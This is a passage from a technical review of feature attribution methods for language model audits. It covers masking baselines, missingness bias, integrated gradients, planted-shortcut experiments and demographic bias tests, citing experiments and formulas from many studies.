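Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Suppose that two copies of this model, trained from different random seeds, give the same score to every real word, including 0.50 for "table". If the first copy gives the mask token 0.30, the attribution of "table" is +0.20. If the second gives it 0.70, the attribution is −0.20, so one copy seems to count "table" as positive and the other as negative. Both copies still rank the words in the same order, because the change in the mask's score shifts every attribution equally, but a verdict that depends on a sign or a threshold can differ between them.

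The first premise is plausible for audits, because an auditor who writes that a model relies on "she" is making a claim about what the model learned. Hase and colleagues did not survey anyone, however. The premise would also fail if an auditor wanted to know how a model handles redacted documents, since the altered texts would then be realistic inputs.

Some removal methods take inputs further from the training distribution than others. BERT saw many mask tokens during pretraining, so they are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Deleting tokens sometimes leaves an ordinary sentence. To compare methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Because the missing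 tokens were the same each time, they attributed the differences in accuracy to the removal method.

Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocked attention did. The differences between methods almost disappeared in new BERT models trained on altered texts as well, which suggests that unfamiliarity with such texts had caused most of the differences.

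Averaging over replacement words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This result fits the account poorly, because the replacements are real words. A likely reason is that a plausible replacement can change the meaning, for example by putting "good" where "bad" was. Accuracy therefore reflects changes in meaning as well as how unusual the altered input is.

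Hase and colleagues supported the third premise mainly by reasoning. They cited evidence that neural networks vary with their random starting numbers even on ordinary inputs, and argued that the training data constrains them less on other inputs. But fine-tuning starts from BERT's pretrained parameters, and BERT had already learned to use the words around a mask. Chance should therefore matter less in a full sentence than in the single-word example, which has no other words to use. The paper's main experiments did not compare how much a word's attribution varies between the ten copies with how much their outputs vary on the original text, which would have tested the premise directly.

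If the premises hold to some degree, so does the conclusion. The argument shows that a large attribution from altered inputs is not enough to establish what the model learned, but not that such attributions are worthless.

### Missingness bias

The damage is worse when strange inputs push a model's predictions in a consistent direction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a study of image classifiers. They blacked out small squares of photographs and gave the altered images to ResNet-50, a network that needs a colour at every point of the image. As more squares went black, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant parts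 first.

This also made the explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours and compared the most important regions for each pair of colours. The results agreed only slightly more than random explanations would have. In another test, they removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. ResNet-50's own explanations did no better than random ones, or than explanations made for a copy of the model trained with a different random seed.

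The researchers avoided the problem by using a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares and processes each one as a token. They left out the tokens for the missing squares instead of painting those squares black. The predictions stayed spread over the classes, and the model's own explanations outperformed the alternatives.

Jain and colleagues wrote that removing words from sentences is comparatively easy. The deletion itself is easy, but it is not equivalent to leaving out an image token. The remaining image tokens keep their original positions, while the words after a deleted word move up. Deleting a word can also break the sentence's grammar, a problem that images don't have. Blocking attention to a word is closer to leaving out an image token.

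Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a formula for the bias. Let $p_c$ be the share of original texts that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random removal of words. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

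Suppose a model labels half of the original texts positive and half negative, but labels 80% positive after masking. The bias is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

or about 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Zero would mean that the shares had not changed. The order of the two distributions matters: exchanging them gives 0.22. Jain and colleagues measured the fall in entropy, or how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. With an even split to begin with, the result is the same. In this example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

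The formula misses changes that cancel out. If the original predictions were split evenly between positive and negative and masking flipped every one, the shares would still be 50/50 and the bias would be zero. The bias can also be high when the model behaves sensibly. If 60% of the original texts are positive, a model with no words left to go on might reasonably predict "positive" every time, which would give a bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. A high value is therefore more informative when the auditor has removed only a few words.

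Missingness bias can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose the name of a religion raises a hate speech score by 0.06, while any mask token raises it by 0.10. Replacing the name with a mask token removes the 0.06 and adds 0.10, so the score rises by 0.04 and the name gets an attribution of −0.04. The auditor would conclude that the name makes the model less likely to flag the comment, when it actually makes the model more likely to flag it.

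To study the bias in text, Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on medical exam questions with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". They report that the bias generally depends strongly on the share of the input removed, and their proposed correction, MCal, works best when fitted separately for each share. This matters for Shapley values, which average over texts missing anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them.

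### Measuring which replacements are out of distribution

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured strangeness from the model's own probabilities. For a text of $n$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

One study used perplexity to test whether altered inputs leave the training distribution. Perplexity is high when a language model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur. The study computed it for 200 original film-review sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of the originals exceeded it. The study then replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted any altered sentence above the threshold as out of distribution.

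The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder. One was an off-the-shelf model trained to follow instructions, and the other was fine-tuned to classify the reviews. The ranges below cover three attribution methods used to choose the tokens.

| Removal method | Off-the-shelf model: out of distribution | Fine-tuned model: out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
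| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |

When a second language model rewrote the selected words, at most 11% of the sentences were out of distribution for either version of the model. The figures for the off-the-shelf model contradict Qin and colleagues' view that a mask token removes a word from a decoder's input without such artifacts. Part of the result for mask and unknown-word tokens may come from the measure, because a model gives these tokens a very low probability wherever they appear. This effect cannot explain the results for deletion and blocked attention, which add no tokens.

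*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports using this kind of measure. It tested perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-likelihood, on OLMo, a model with public training data. Perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh concluded that fine-tuned models tolerate altered text better, but the very low percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. With mask tokens, the fine-tuned model classified fewer than 1% of altered sentences as unusual, which is below the rate expected for the original sentences. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect unusual text, so the model may have become worse at detecting such text without becoming better at handling it. The BERT models of Hase and colleagues were also fine-tuned, and they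 lost accuracy at different rates depending on the removal method.

In a second, more convincing result, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods by how few words they had to replace to change the prediction. The rankings for the fine-tuned model were similar whatever the replacement, but those for the off-the-shelf model agreed well only when a language model wrote the replacements. This suggests that the replacement method matters more when auditors prompt a general-purpose model directly than when they audit a fine-tuned classifier, although the comparison covers only one small model.

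Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) provide newer measurements in *Jacobian Scopes* on six Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens in each text, once with zero embeddings and once with padding embeddings, and averaged the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. As a control, they also replaced randomly chosen tokens.

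Removing random tokens takes away about the same information whether they are replaced with zeros or padding, so a difference in scores reflects the replacement. On a translation task with the smallest Gemma model, random removal scored 0.41 with zeros and 0.85 with padding. The best attribution method scored 1.39 with zeros but only 1.04 with padding, so with padding, removing random tokens did about four-fifths as much damage as removing the tokens that method selected. Padding made random removal more damaging in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, all except the two with the larger Gemma model. A replacement that is relatively harmless in one model may therefore not be harmless in another, even within the same family.

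### Blended embeddings in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives the model strange inputs both at the baseline and along the path from it to the real text. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, proposed a change to each.

The first proposal is to use the mask embedding as the baseline instead of the padding embedding. Enguehard argued that the padding embedding could lie close to some words and far from others because training never adjusts it. Attributions would then depend partly on these arbitrary distances. The mask token replaces many different words during training, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all words. Enguehard compared the resulting explanations for three encoders on three sets of film reviews, but did not measure the distances themselves.

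The quality measure was comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. On long reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.19 with padding as the baseline and 0.53 with the mask token. Discretized integrated gradients, which moves through real words instead of blends, beat the ordinary method in all nine combinations of model and dataset with padding, but lost in all nine with the mask. The choice of baseline therefore mattered more than whether the path avoided blended words. However, the test removes words, so it may favour a baseline that resembles its removal method. Decoders such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so Enguehard recommends padding for them.

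The second proposal concerns the path. Ordinary integrated gradients moves every word away from the baseline at once, so halfway along, the whole sentence consists of blends and may have a different meaning or none. Enguehard's method moves one word at a time and leaves the others as they are. For the $i$-th word, the attributions of the numbers in its embedding add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

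where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the text with only that word masked. The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score with a mask token. Apart from approximation error and a final rescaling that is the same for every word in the text, the method therefore gives the same scores as masking each word in turn. The blends cancel out. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients on comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations with the mask, which is an argument for simple masking in encoders as much as for a new kind of path.

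In large decoders, integrated gradients' path from baseline to input can badly distort attributions. Liu and colleagues applied the method with a zero baseline to Llama 3.2 as it predicted that a person was "liberal". The gradient at the real input pointed to "Columbia" as the most influential word. Integrated gradients assigned much of the attribution to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia".

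Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. About 1% of the way along, the interpolated input was almost all zeros, and the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. They attribute this to attention sinks. Many language models give a large share of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients, but the large values near the baseline dominated the total.

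This diagnosis rests on a close look at one example. Liu and colleagues also measured the length of each token's attribution vector, whereas the usual method is to add up its values. Adding them up would let positive and negative values cancel, which might reduce the pile-up. Integrated gradients also did not always do badly in their tests. For the larger Gemma model on the translation task, it was the best of five attribution methods when they replaced removed words with zeros. When they used padding instead, it tied for last, and the method that had been last came first.

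The pile-up could affect studies of model behaviour that use a zero baseline. Singh and Chaudhary looked for words that lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test, and discarded the scores of the instructions they had wrapped around each prompt. This removes any excess credit on the instructions, but the scores of the remaining words still come from the same path through nearly empty inputs.

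## Audits for reliance on shortcuts

Auditors rarely know for certain which words a trained model relies on, so they usually have nothing to check the attributions against. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut. They train a model on data in which an invented word reveals the label, confirm that the model uses the word, and see whether an attribution method ranks it first. They can then change the baseline and count how often the word drops out of first place.

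In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common attribution methods to one sentence read by a BERT classifier. "Eastwood" got the highest score of any word from one method, a middling score from integrated gradients, and the lowest from LIME and a fourth method. A developer who suspected the model of judging films by the names in them could have concluded that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method used.

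### The planted-cue protocol

Bastings and colleagues used two sets of film reviews, one short and one long, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a cue. The simplest is a single invented token, "#0" for one label and "#1" for the other. A harder kind counts only if a second special token is also in the text. In the third kind, the order of two tokens determines the label.
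2. Copy some real examples, insert the cue at random positions and set the label to match it. Add these copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue.
5. Score the words of these texts with each attribution method and check whether the cue comes out on top.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so a single cue token did not predict the label.

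The fourth step checks that the models learned the planted cue, so that the audit has a known answer. BERT models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly for every combination of dataset and cue, so they had learned the cue. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Planting the cue lowered average accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would probably not have noticed the shortcut.

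The researchers measured precision, the share of the cue's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. For a single-token cue, a precision of 0.29 means that the cue ranked first in 29% of the texts. For a two-token cue, they looked at the top two places, so finding one of the two tokens in every text gives 0.50.

### How much the baseline mattered

The table gives the precision for BERT. The last column is the average over all nine combinations of dataset and cue. The integrated gradients rows use 100 steps and the LIME rows use 3,000 altered copies of each text.

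| Method and setting | Short reviews, one token | Long reviews, one token | Comments, one token | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
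| Integrated gradients, probability, mask baseline | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, padding baseline | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For integrated gradients on the logit, changing the baseline from zeros to the mask raised the average precision from 0.44 to 0.65. In long reviews, an auditor using the zero baseline would have had to read, on average, 105 places down the ranking to reach a single-token cue. With the mask baseline, the cue almost always ranked first.

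The mask baseline lost this advantage when integrated gradients was applied to the probability instead of the logit. Its average fell to 0.43, about the same as the zero baseline's, which the switch did not affect. On the toxicity data, the mask did worse than zeros for all three cues. Using a mask baseline for BERT is therefore sound advice only when the auditor is explaining logits.

The way tokens were removed mattered less for LIME. The unknown-word token did best on average and deletion did worst, but the gap was only 0.07. Raising the number of altered copies from 100 to 3,000 had about twice that effect. The difference was largest for short reviews with a cue that depended on a second token, where precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen unknown words but no masks during fine-tuning, which agrees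 with Hase and colleagues' argument that a mask is out of distribution for a fine-tuned classifier.

How the auditor reduces a gradient to a single score had a much larger effect, though it is unrelated to removal. A word's gradient contains one number for each number in the word's embedding. Using the gradient's length as the score gave an average precision of 0.98, the best result for BERT, while using the mean of its numbers gave 0.42. Neither needs a baseline. But the length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the label. Bastings and colleagues think Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a planted word in only 12–13% of short reviews because they used the mean.

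These rankings did not hold for the study's other model, an LSTM, which is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. On the LSTM, the length of the gradient averaged only 0.61. Integrated gradients on logits did slightly better with zeros (0.88) than with the unknown-word token (0.84), and LIME did equally well with deletion and the unknown-word token. Auditors therefore have to measure the effect of a baseline for each type of model.

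The study is also limited because each figure comes from a single training run and the cues predicted the label perfectly, which real shortcuts seldom do. The cues were also new to the vocabulary, so BERT learned their embeddings only during fine-tuning, and the distance of these embeddings from a baseline may not be typical of ordinary words.

The study is also old for this field, and BERT dates from 2018. Researchers have since planted shortcuts in GPT-2, a small decoder from 2019, and tested suspected shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa as recently as August 2026. Those later studies did not compare baselines or audit large current models. The figures in the table are good evidence that a baseline can hide a known shortcut, but they don't reliably show how often this would happen in a current decoder.

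### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training data. In positive test reviews, replacing the original actor's name with the one planted in negative reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. In negative test reviews, substituting the name planted in positive reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model classified reviews by the name almost every time.

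To find out how the shortcut affected the prediction, the researchers ran the model on a review containing the actor's name and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a neutral name. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended mainly to the actor's name and pushed the prediction at the final position towards a label.

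The researchers turned this finding into a method called head-based token attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads that clearly favour one label. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)} A_i^{l,h}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\bigl(x_i^{\,l-1} W^{l,h}\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the selected heads $h$ in layers $l$. $A_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that the head pays to the token from the final position. The second factor is the difference between the two labels' logits that the head would produce if it copied only that token's information, with $x_i^{l-1}$ as the model's internal numbers for the token and $W^{l,h}$ as the head's learned weights. If a head gives a surname 0.6 of its attention and the copied information favours "negative" by 2, the head contributes 1.2 to the surname's score. Nothing is missing from the text, so the auditor has no baseline to choose.

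Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each tested once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name. A useful method should give the shortcut name a higher score than the random one. HTA and LIME did this about equally well, and both did it better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold in advance.

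In reviews without planted names, HTA and LIME each placed 29 common sentiment words among a sentence's five highest scores, and integrated gradients placed 16. In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", HTA gave its highest score to "10", LIME to "vampire" and integrated gradients to "annoy". HTA needs one run of the model per text, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

The weak result for integrated gradients is hard to interpret because the researchers do not report its baseline. For BERT, changing only the baseline moved precision from 0.29 to 0.71 on one task. HTA also had an advantage because its designers based it on the mechanism they had found for these same names. They warn that it may fail when a model combines information from a whole sentence, because the model may store the result at the full stop, and HTA would then attribute the output to the full stop.

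Switching the heads off gives better evidence that they carry the shortcut. With the heads off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. But this is still a form of removal, and the researchers note that later heads can compensate for those switched off, so a small effect would not have shown that a head was unimportant.

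### Testing a suspected shortcut by rewriting

An auditor of a real model has no planted cue to look for and must start from suspected shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test such suspicions by rewriting the text. Their main experiment used classifiers that judge whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. A known shortcut in this task is to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "never".

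A language model first reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, which reduced 625 candidates to 10. These tests describe the data and not the classifier. For each pattern, GPT-4o therefore makes a small edit that removes it but keeps the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. The effect on one example is

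$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a shortcut as confirmed if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Tests confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, and the results were the same for all three training seeds. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three contradiction patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data. An auditor who looked only at the data would have expected the same shortcuts in both.

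The pattern with the strongest link to its label failed the test for both models. It combined "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example is weak support. The average fall was 7.4 points, about as large as for some patterns that passed, and the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

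In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. But an edit can change other things about a sentence, and the generator removed all the suspected patterns when several occurred together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for any one pattern. The approach also misses shortcuts that a line of code can't detect, such as a writer's style.

On film reviews, the researchers tested 13 patterns of sentiment words such as "stupid" and "superb", and confirmed none. They had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. The classifier may still use them. A rewrite has to preserve the review's sentiment, so it may replace "stupid" with another insult. If the prediction doesn't change, the model does not depend on that particular word. Deleting "stupid" could still change the prediction a great deal, and a deletion-based attribution would then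 give the word a high score. Both results would be correct, but only the rewrite tests whether the word is a shortcut.

### Inserted and deleted words

Deletion has another weakness as a test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) studied this weakness inside GPT-2 Small. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The attributions scored these features, rather than words, by how much they contributed to a prediction of the sentence's sentiment.

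The researchers made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits: deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence, and adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the internal features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature outranks a random one, so guessing would score 0.5.

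SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. The model did respond to the deletions, since its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs, compared with 70% for insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features by small amounts, so none stands out. They conclude that features may still carry the information even if switching one off has no effect.

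The insertions and deletions also differed in position. The researchers added the new clause at the end of the sentence, where they also read the model's internal state, whereas a deleted word could have come from anywhere. The insertion score may therefore be higher partly because the edit was closer to the point of measurement. A fairer test would insert and delete the same word in the same place. The experiment also covers one small model, one layer and one task, and measures internal features, so it does not show that deletion fails for word attributions.

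### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Experiments with planted cues show that some baselines work better than others on particular models. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied what attributions can guarantee for any model. They treated an audit as a test between two answers, such as "the model relies on this watermark" and "it does not". They proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some of these tests.

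Completeness means the same here as for integrated gradients, except that a baseline made up of several inputs counts with its average output. A method is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem also has conditions on the setting:

- The inputs are continuous numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel or the numbers in an embedding.
- The possible models include functions that bend freely, as neural networks can.
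- The question concerns the model's behaviour close to the real input, and the baseline includes points further away.

Two models with a single feature can have the same attribution but respond differently to small changes near the real input. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and its real value is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.7 at the real input. Model B's output reaches 0.7 by the halfway point and then stays flat. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 0.2 in both models, but near the real input, small changes in the feature affect only model A's output. An auditor who sees only the attribution can't distinguish the models, so any rule that flags model A also wrongly flags model B. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because functions like these can be added to form a larger model.

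A different baseline can separate this pair. With the baseline at 0.5, model A gets an attribution of 0.1 and model B gets 0. But a third model whose output rises from 0.6 at the halfway point to 0.7 at 0.75 and then stays flat would also get 0.1, although it ignores small changes near the real input. A similar counterexample exists for any fixed baseline outside the region of interest. The theorem therefore rules out a baseline that is safe for every model. Some baselines are still better than others for the models people actually train, as the BERT results show.

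*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that an auditor cannot avoid choosing a baseline by asking for completeness without one. A model that always outputs 0.7 ignores every feature, so every attribution should be zero, but without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 0.7.

Text embeddings are continuous, but auditors seldom care about tiny changes to an embedding. They want to know what happens when one word replaces another. If a one-word text is compared with a mask token, completeness means that the word's attribution score equals the exact change in output for that replacement. The score does not determine the effect of any other replacement.

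This theorem does not apply to leave-one-out scores or plain gradients, because they are not complete. These methods can still fail, as the LSTM results show for gradients.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that the result depends on complicated functions with many bends and leaves practitioners without a clear way forward. It shows that attributions to single features can also fail for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves separately that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently, so choosing a better baseline would not remove the problem.

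Bilodeau and colleagues proved that brute force, which means stating the question precisely and running the model on many relevant inputs, can do better than SHAP and integrated gradients. An auditor can test for a shortcut this way by rewriting sentences to remove one suspected pattern. This requires more runs of the model, and the auditor has to know what to look for.

*Matryoshka Attribution* takes up another of their suggestions, optimising directly for the task (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The method learns an order of importance for a model's internal parts by keeping some and replacing the others, aiming to preserve a behaviour that the user specifies. It is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply. But the replacement values come from running the model on a second input, which the auditor still has to choose.

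## Audits for demographic bias

An auditor who suspects demographic bias already knows to examine names, pronouns and terms for groups, such as "she", "Black" or "Muslim". It is harder to choose what to compare them with.

### Deleting, hiding or swapping an identity word

Suppose a hate speech classifier receives the comment "My Muslim neighbours are loud". Deleting "Muslim" tests whether mentioning the religion matters, masking it tests whether revealing the word matters, and swapping it for "Christian" tests whether the model treats the two groups differently. As in the hiring example, the results can conflict. In this invented case, the comment scores 0.25 with the word deleted and 0.50 with it masked.

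| | "Muslim" | "Christian" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full comment | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Attribution under deletion | +0.15 | +0.13 | 0.02 |
| Attribution under masking | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Deleting "Muslim" suggests that the word makes the model much more likely to flag the comment, while masking it suggests the reverse. Replacing it with "Christian" shows that the model treats the two religions almost alike. The model may still be a poor classifier because it flags comments more readily if they mention any religion, but that is a different fault from favouring Christians.

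The last column is constant because removing either word leaves the same text. With $x_M$ and $x_C$ for the two comments and $\tilde{x}$ for the text without the word,

$$\bigl[f(x_M) - f(\tilde{x})\bigr] - \bigl[f(x_C) - f(\tilde{x})\bigr] = f(x_M) - f(x_C)$$

An auditor who compares the leave-one-out scores of two groups in otherwise identical sentences therefore measures the effect of the swap, whatever the removal method. Even missingness bias cancels out, but not if the auditor looks at one group's score alone or averages each group's scores over different comments. By the same equation, a single attribution can stand in for a swap when the other group's word has an attribution close to zero.

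### The case for masking

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) argues for hiding identity words. COFT is a method for reducing bias, not an audit, but it relies on the same kind of comparison. It runs a model on the original prompt and on a copy with the identity words masked, then mixes the two sets of logits before choosing each new token.

They object to deletion because it changes the syntax and moves the later words, so the model's attention shifts for reasons unrelated to identity. They object to swapping because it adds a new identity instead of taking one away. Masking keeps the sentence's structure and removes only the word. They use one mask per token to keep all positions the same, so a term such as "Middle Eastern" gets two. With this method, the cancellation in the equation above fails if one group's word becomes one mask and the other's becomes two.

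The mask is the weak point, because Fayyazi and colleagues tested only decoders (Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen2 models), which aren't pretrained with a mask token. They write that the mask only has to preserve the input's structure, and that any token with little meaning will do. Such a token avoids the shift in positions that deletion causes, but it doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem.

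COFT reduced toxic output to 44% of its original rate with the mask marker as filler, 47% with "a person", and 46% with "someone". Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points with all three. COFT therefore does not seem to depend much on the filler. But these figures are averages over many prompts, measured after COFT has mixed the logits and filtered the tokens, so they could hide large differences in the attribution of a particular word. The comparison also left out deletion and swapping, so it does not show that masking is better than either.

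Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that masking can remove information the model needs. Hiding "Jewish" in a sentence about a Jewish holiday leaves it unclear which holiday is meant, and hiding "Maria" makes it harder to tell who "she" is in the next sentence.

Masking a demographic term could mislead an auditor. In one example, the prompt describes police stopping a Latino driver for a broken taillight and asks who probably got a ticket. Masking "Latino" lowered the probability of the answer "the Latino driver" from 0.38 to 0.05 and raised that of "the driver" from 0.22 to 0.34. An unbiased model would change in the same way, because the prompt no longer contains the word. A better test would describe the driver as white and check whether "the white driver" is as likely an answer as "the Latino driver" was.

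### Attributions in hate speech detection

Most attribution methods remove words, while questions about fairness usually concern swaps. Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions can nevertheless identify unfair predictions. They took comments that mention race, gender or religion from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and swapped the identity words for those of the other groups. They then measured how far the probability of the predicted label moved, which they call individual unfairness:

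$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the comment, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for group $g'$. With two groups, the unfairness is the size of the change in score, but with three, changes in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the Muslim version of a comment scores 0.40, the Christian version 0.30 and the Jewish version 0.50, the unfairness of the Muslim version is zero.

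The next step was to correlate this measure with the attribution of the identity word. The table shows some results for race in Civil Comments. "Length" and "mean" are two ways to reduce the numbers for a word's embedding to one score.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
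| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Leave-one-out did best on BERT, and methods that use the length did best on Qwen. The length of the gradient also beat its mean when Bastings and colleagues looked for planted cues in BERT. Wang and colleagues think the mean does badly because it depends on correctly estimating the direction of each word's contribution. Even the best correlation for Qwen, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness, so an attribution is weak evidence of whether a particular decision was unfair.

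SHAP's poor result may not reflect the method fairly, because the run seems to have used few samples. It took less than half as long as leave-one-out, which runs the model once for each token.

Wang and colleagues computed the leave-one-out, integrated gradients and SHAP scores with the Captum library, but they do not state which baselines they used and report no comparison between baselines. They name the replacement token only for a separate test of faithfulness, where they used the mask token for BERT and the padding token for Qwen. The order of the methods in the table might change with the baseline, as it could in the planted-cue experiments. Gradients and attention weights need no baseline, so their scores do not depend on this choice.

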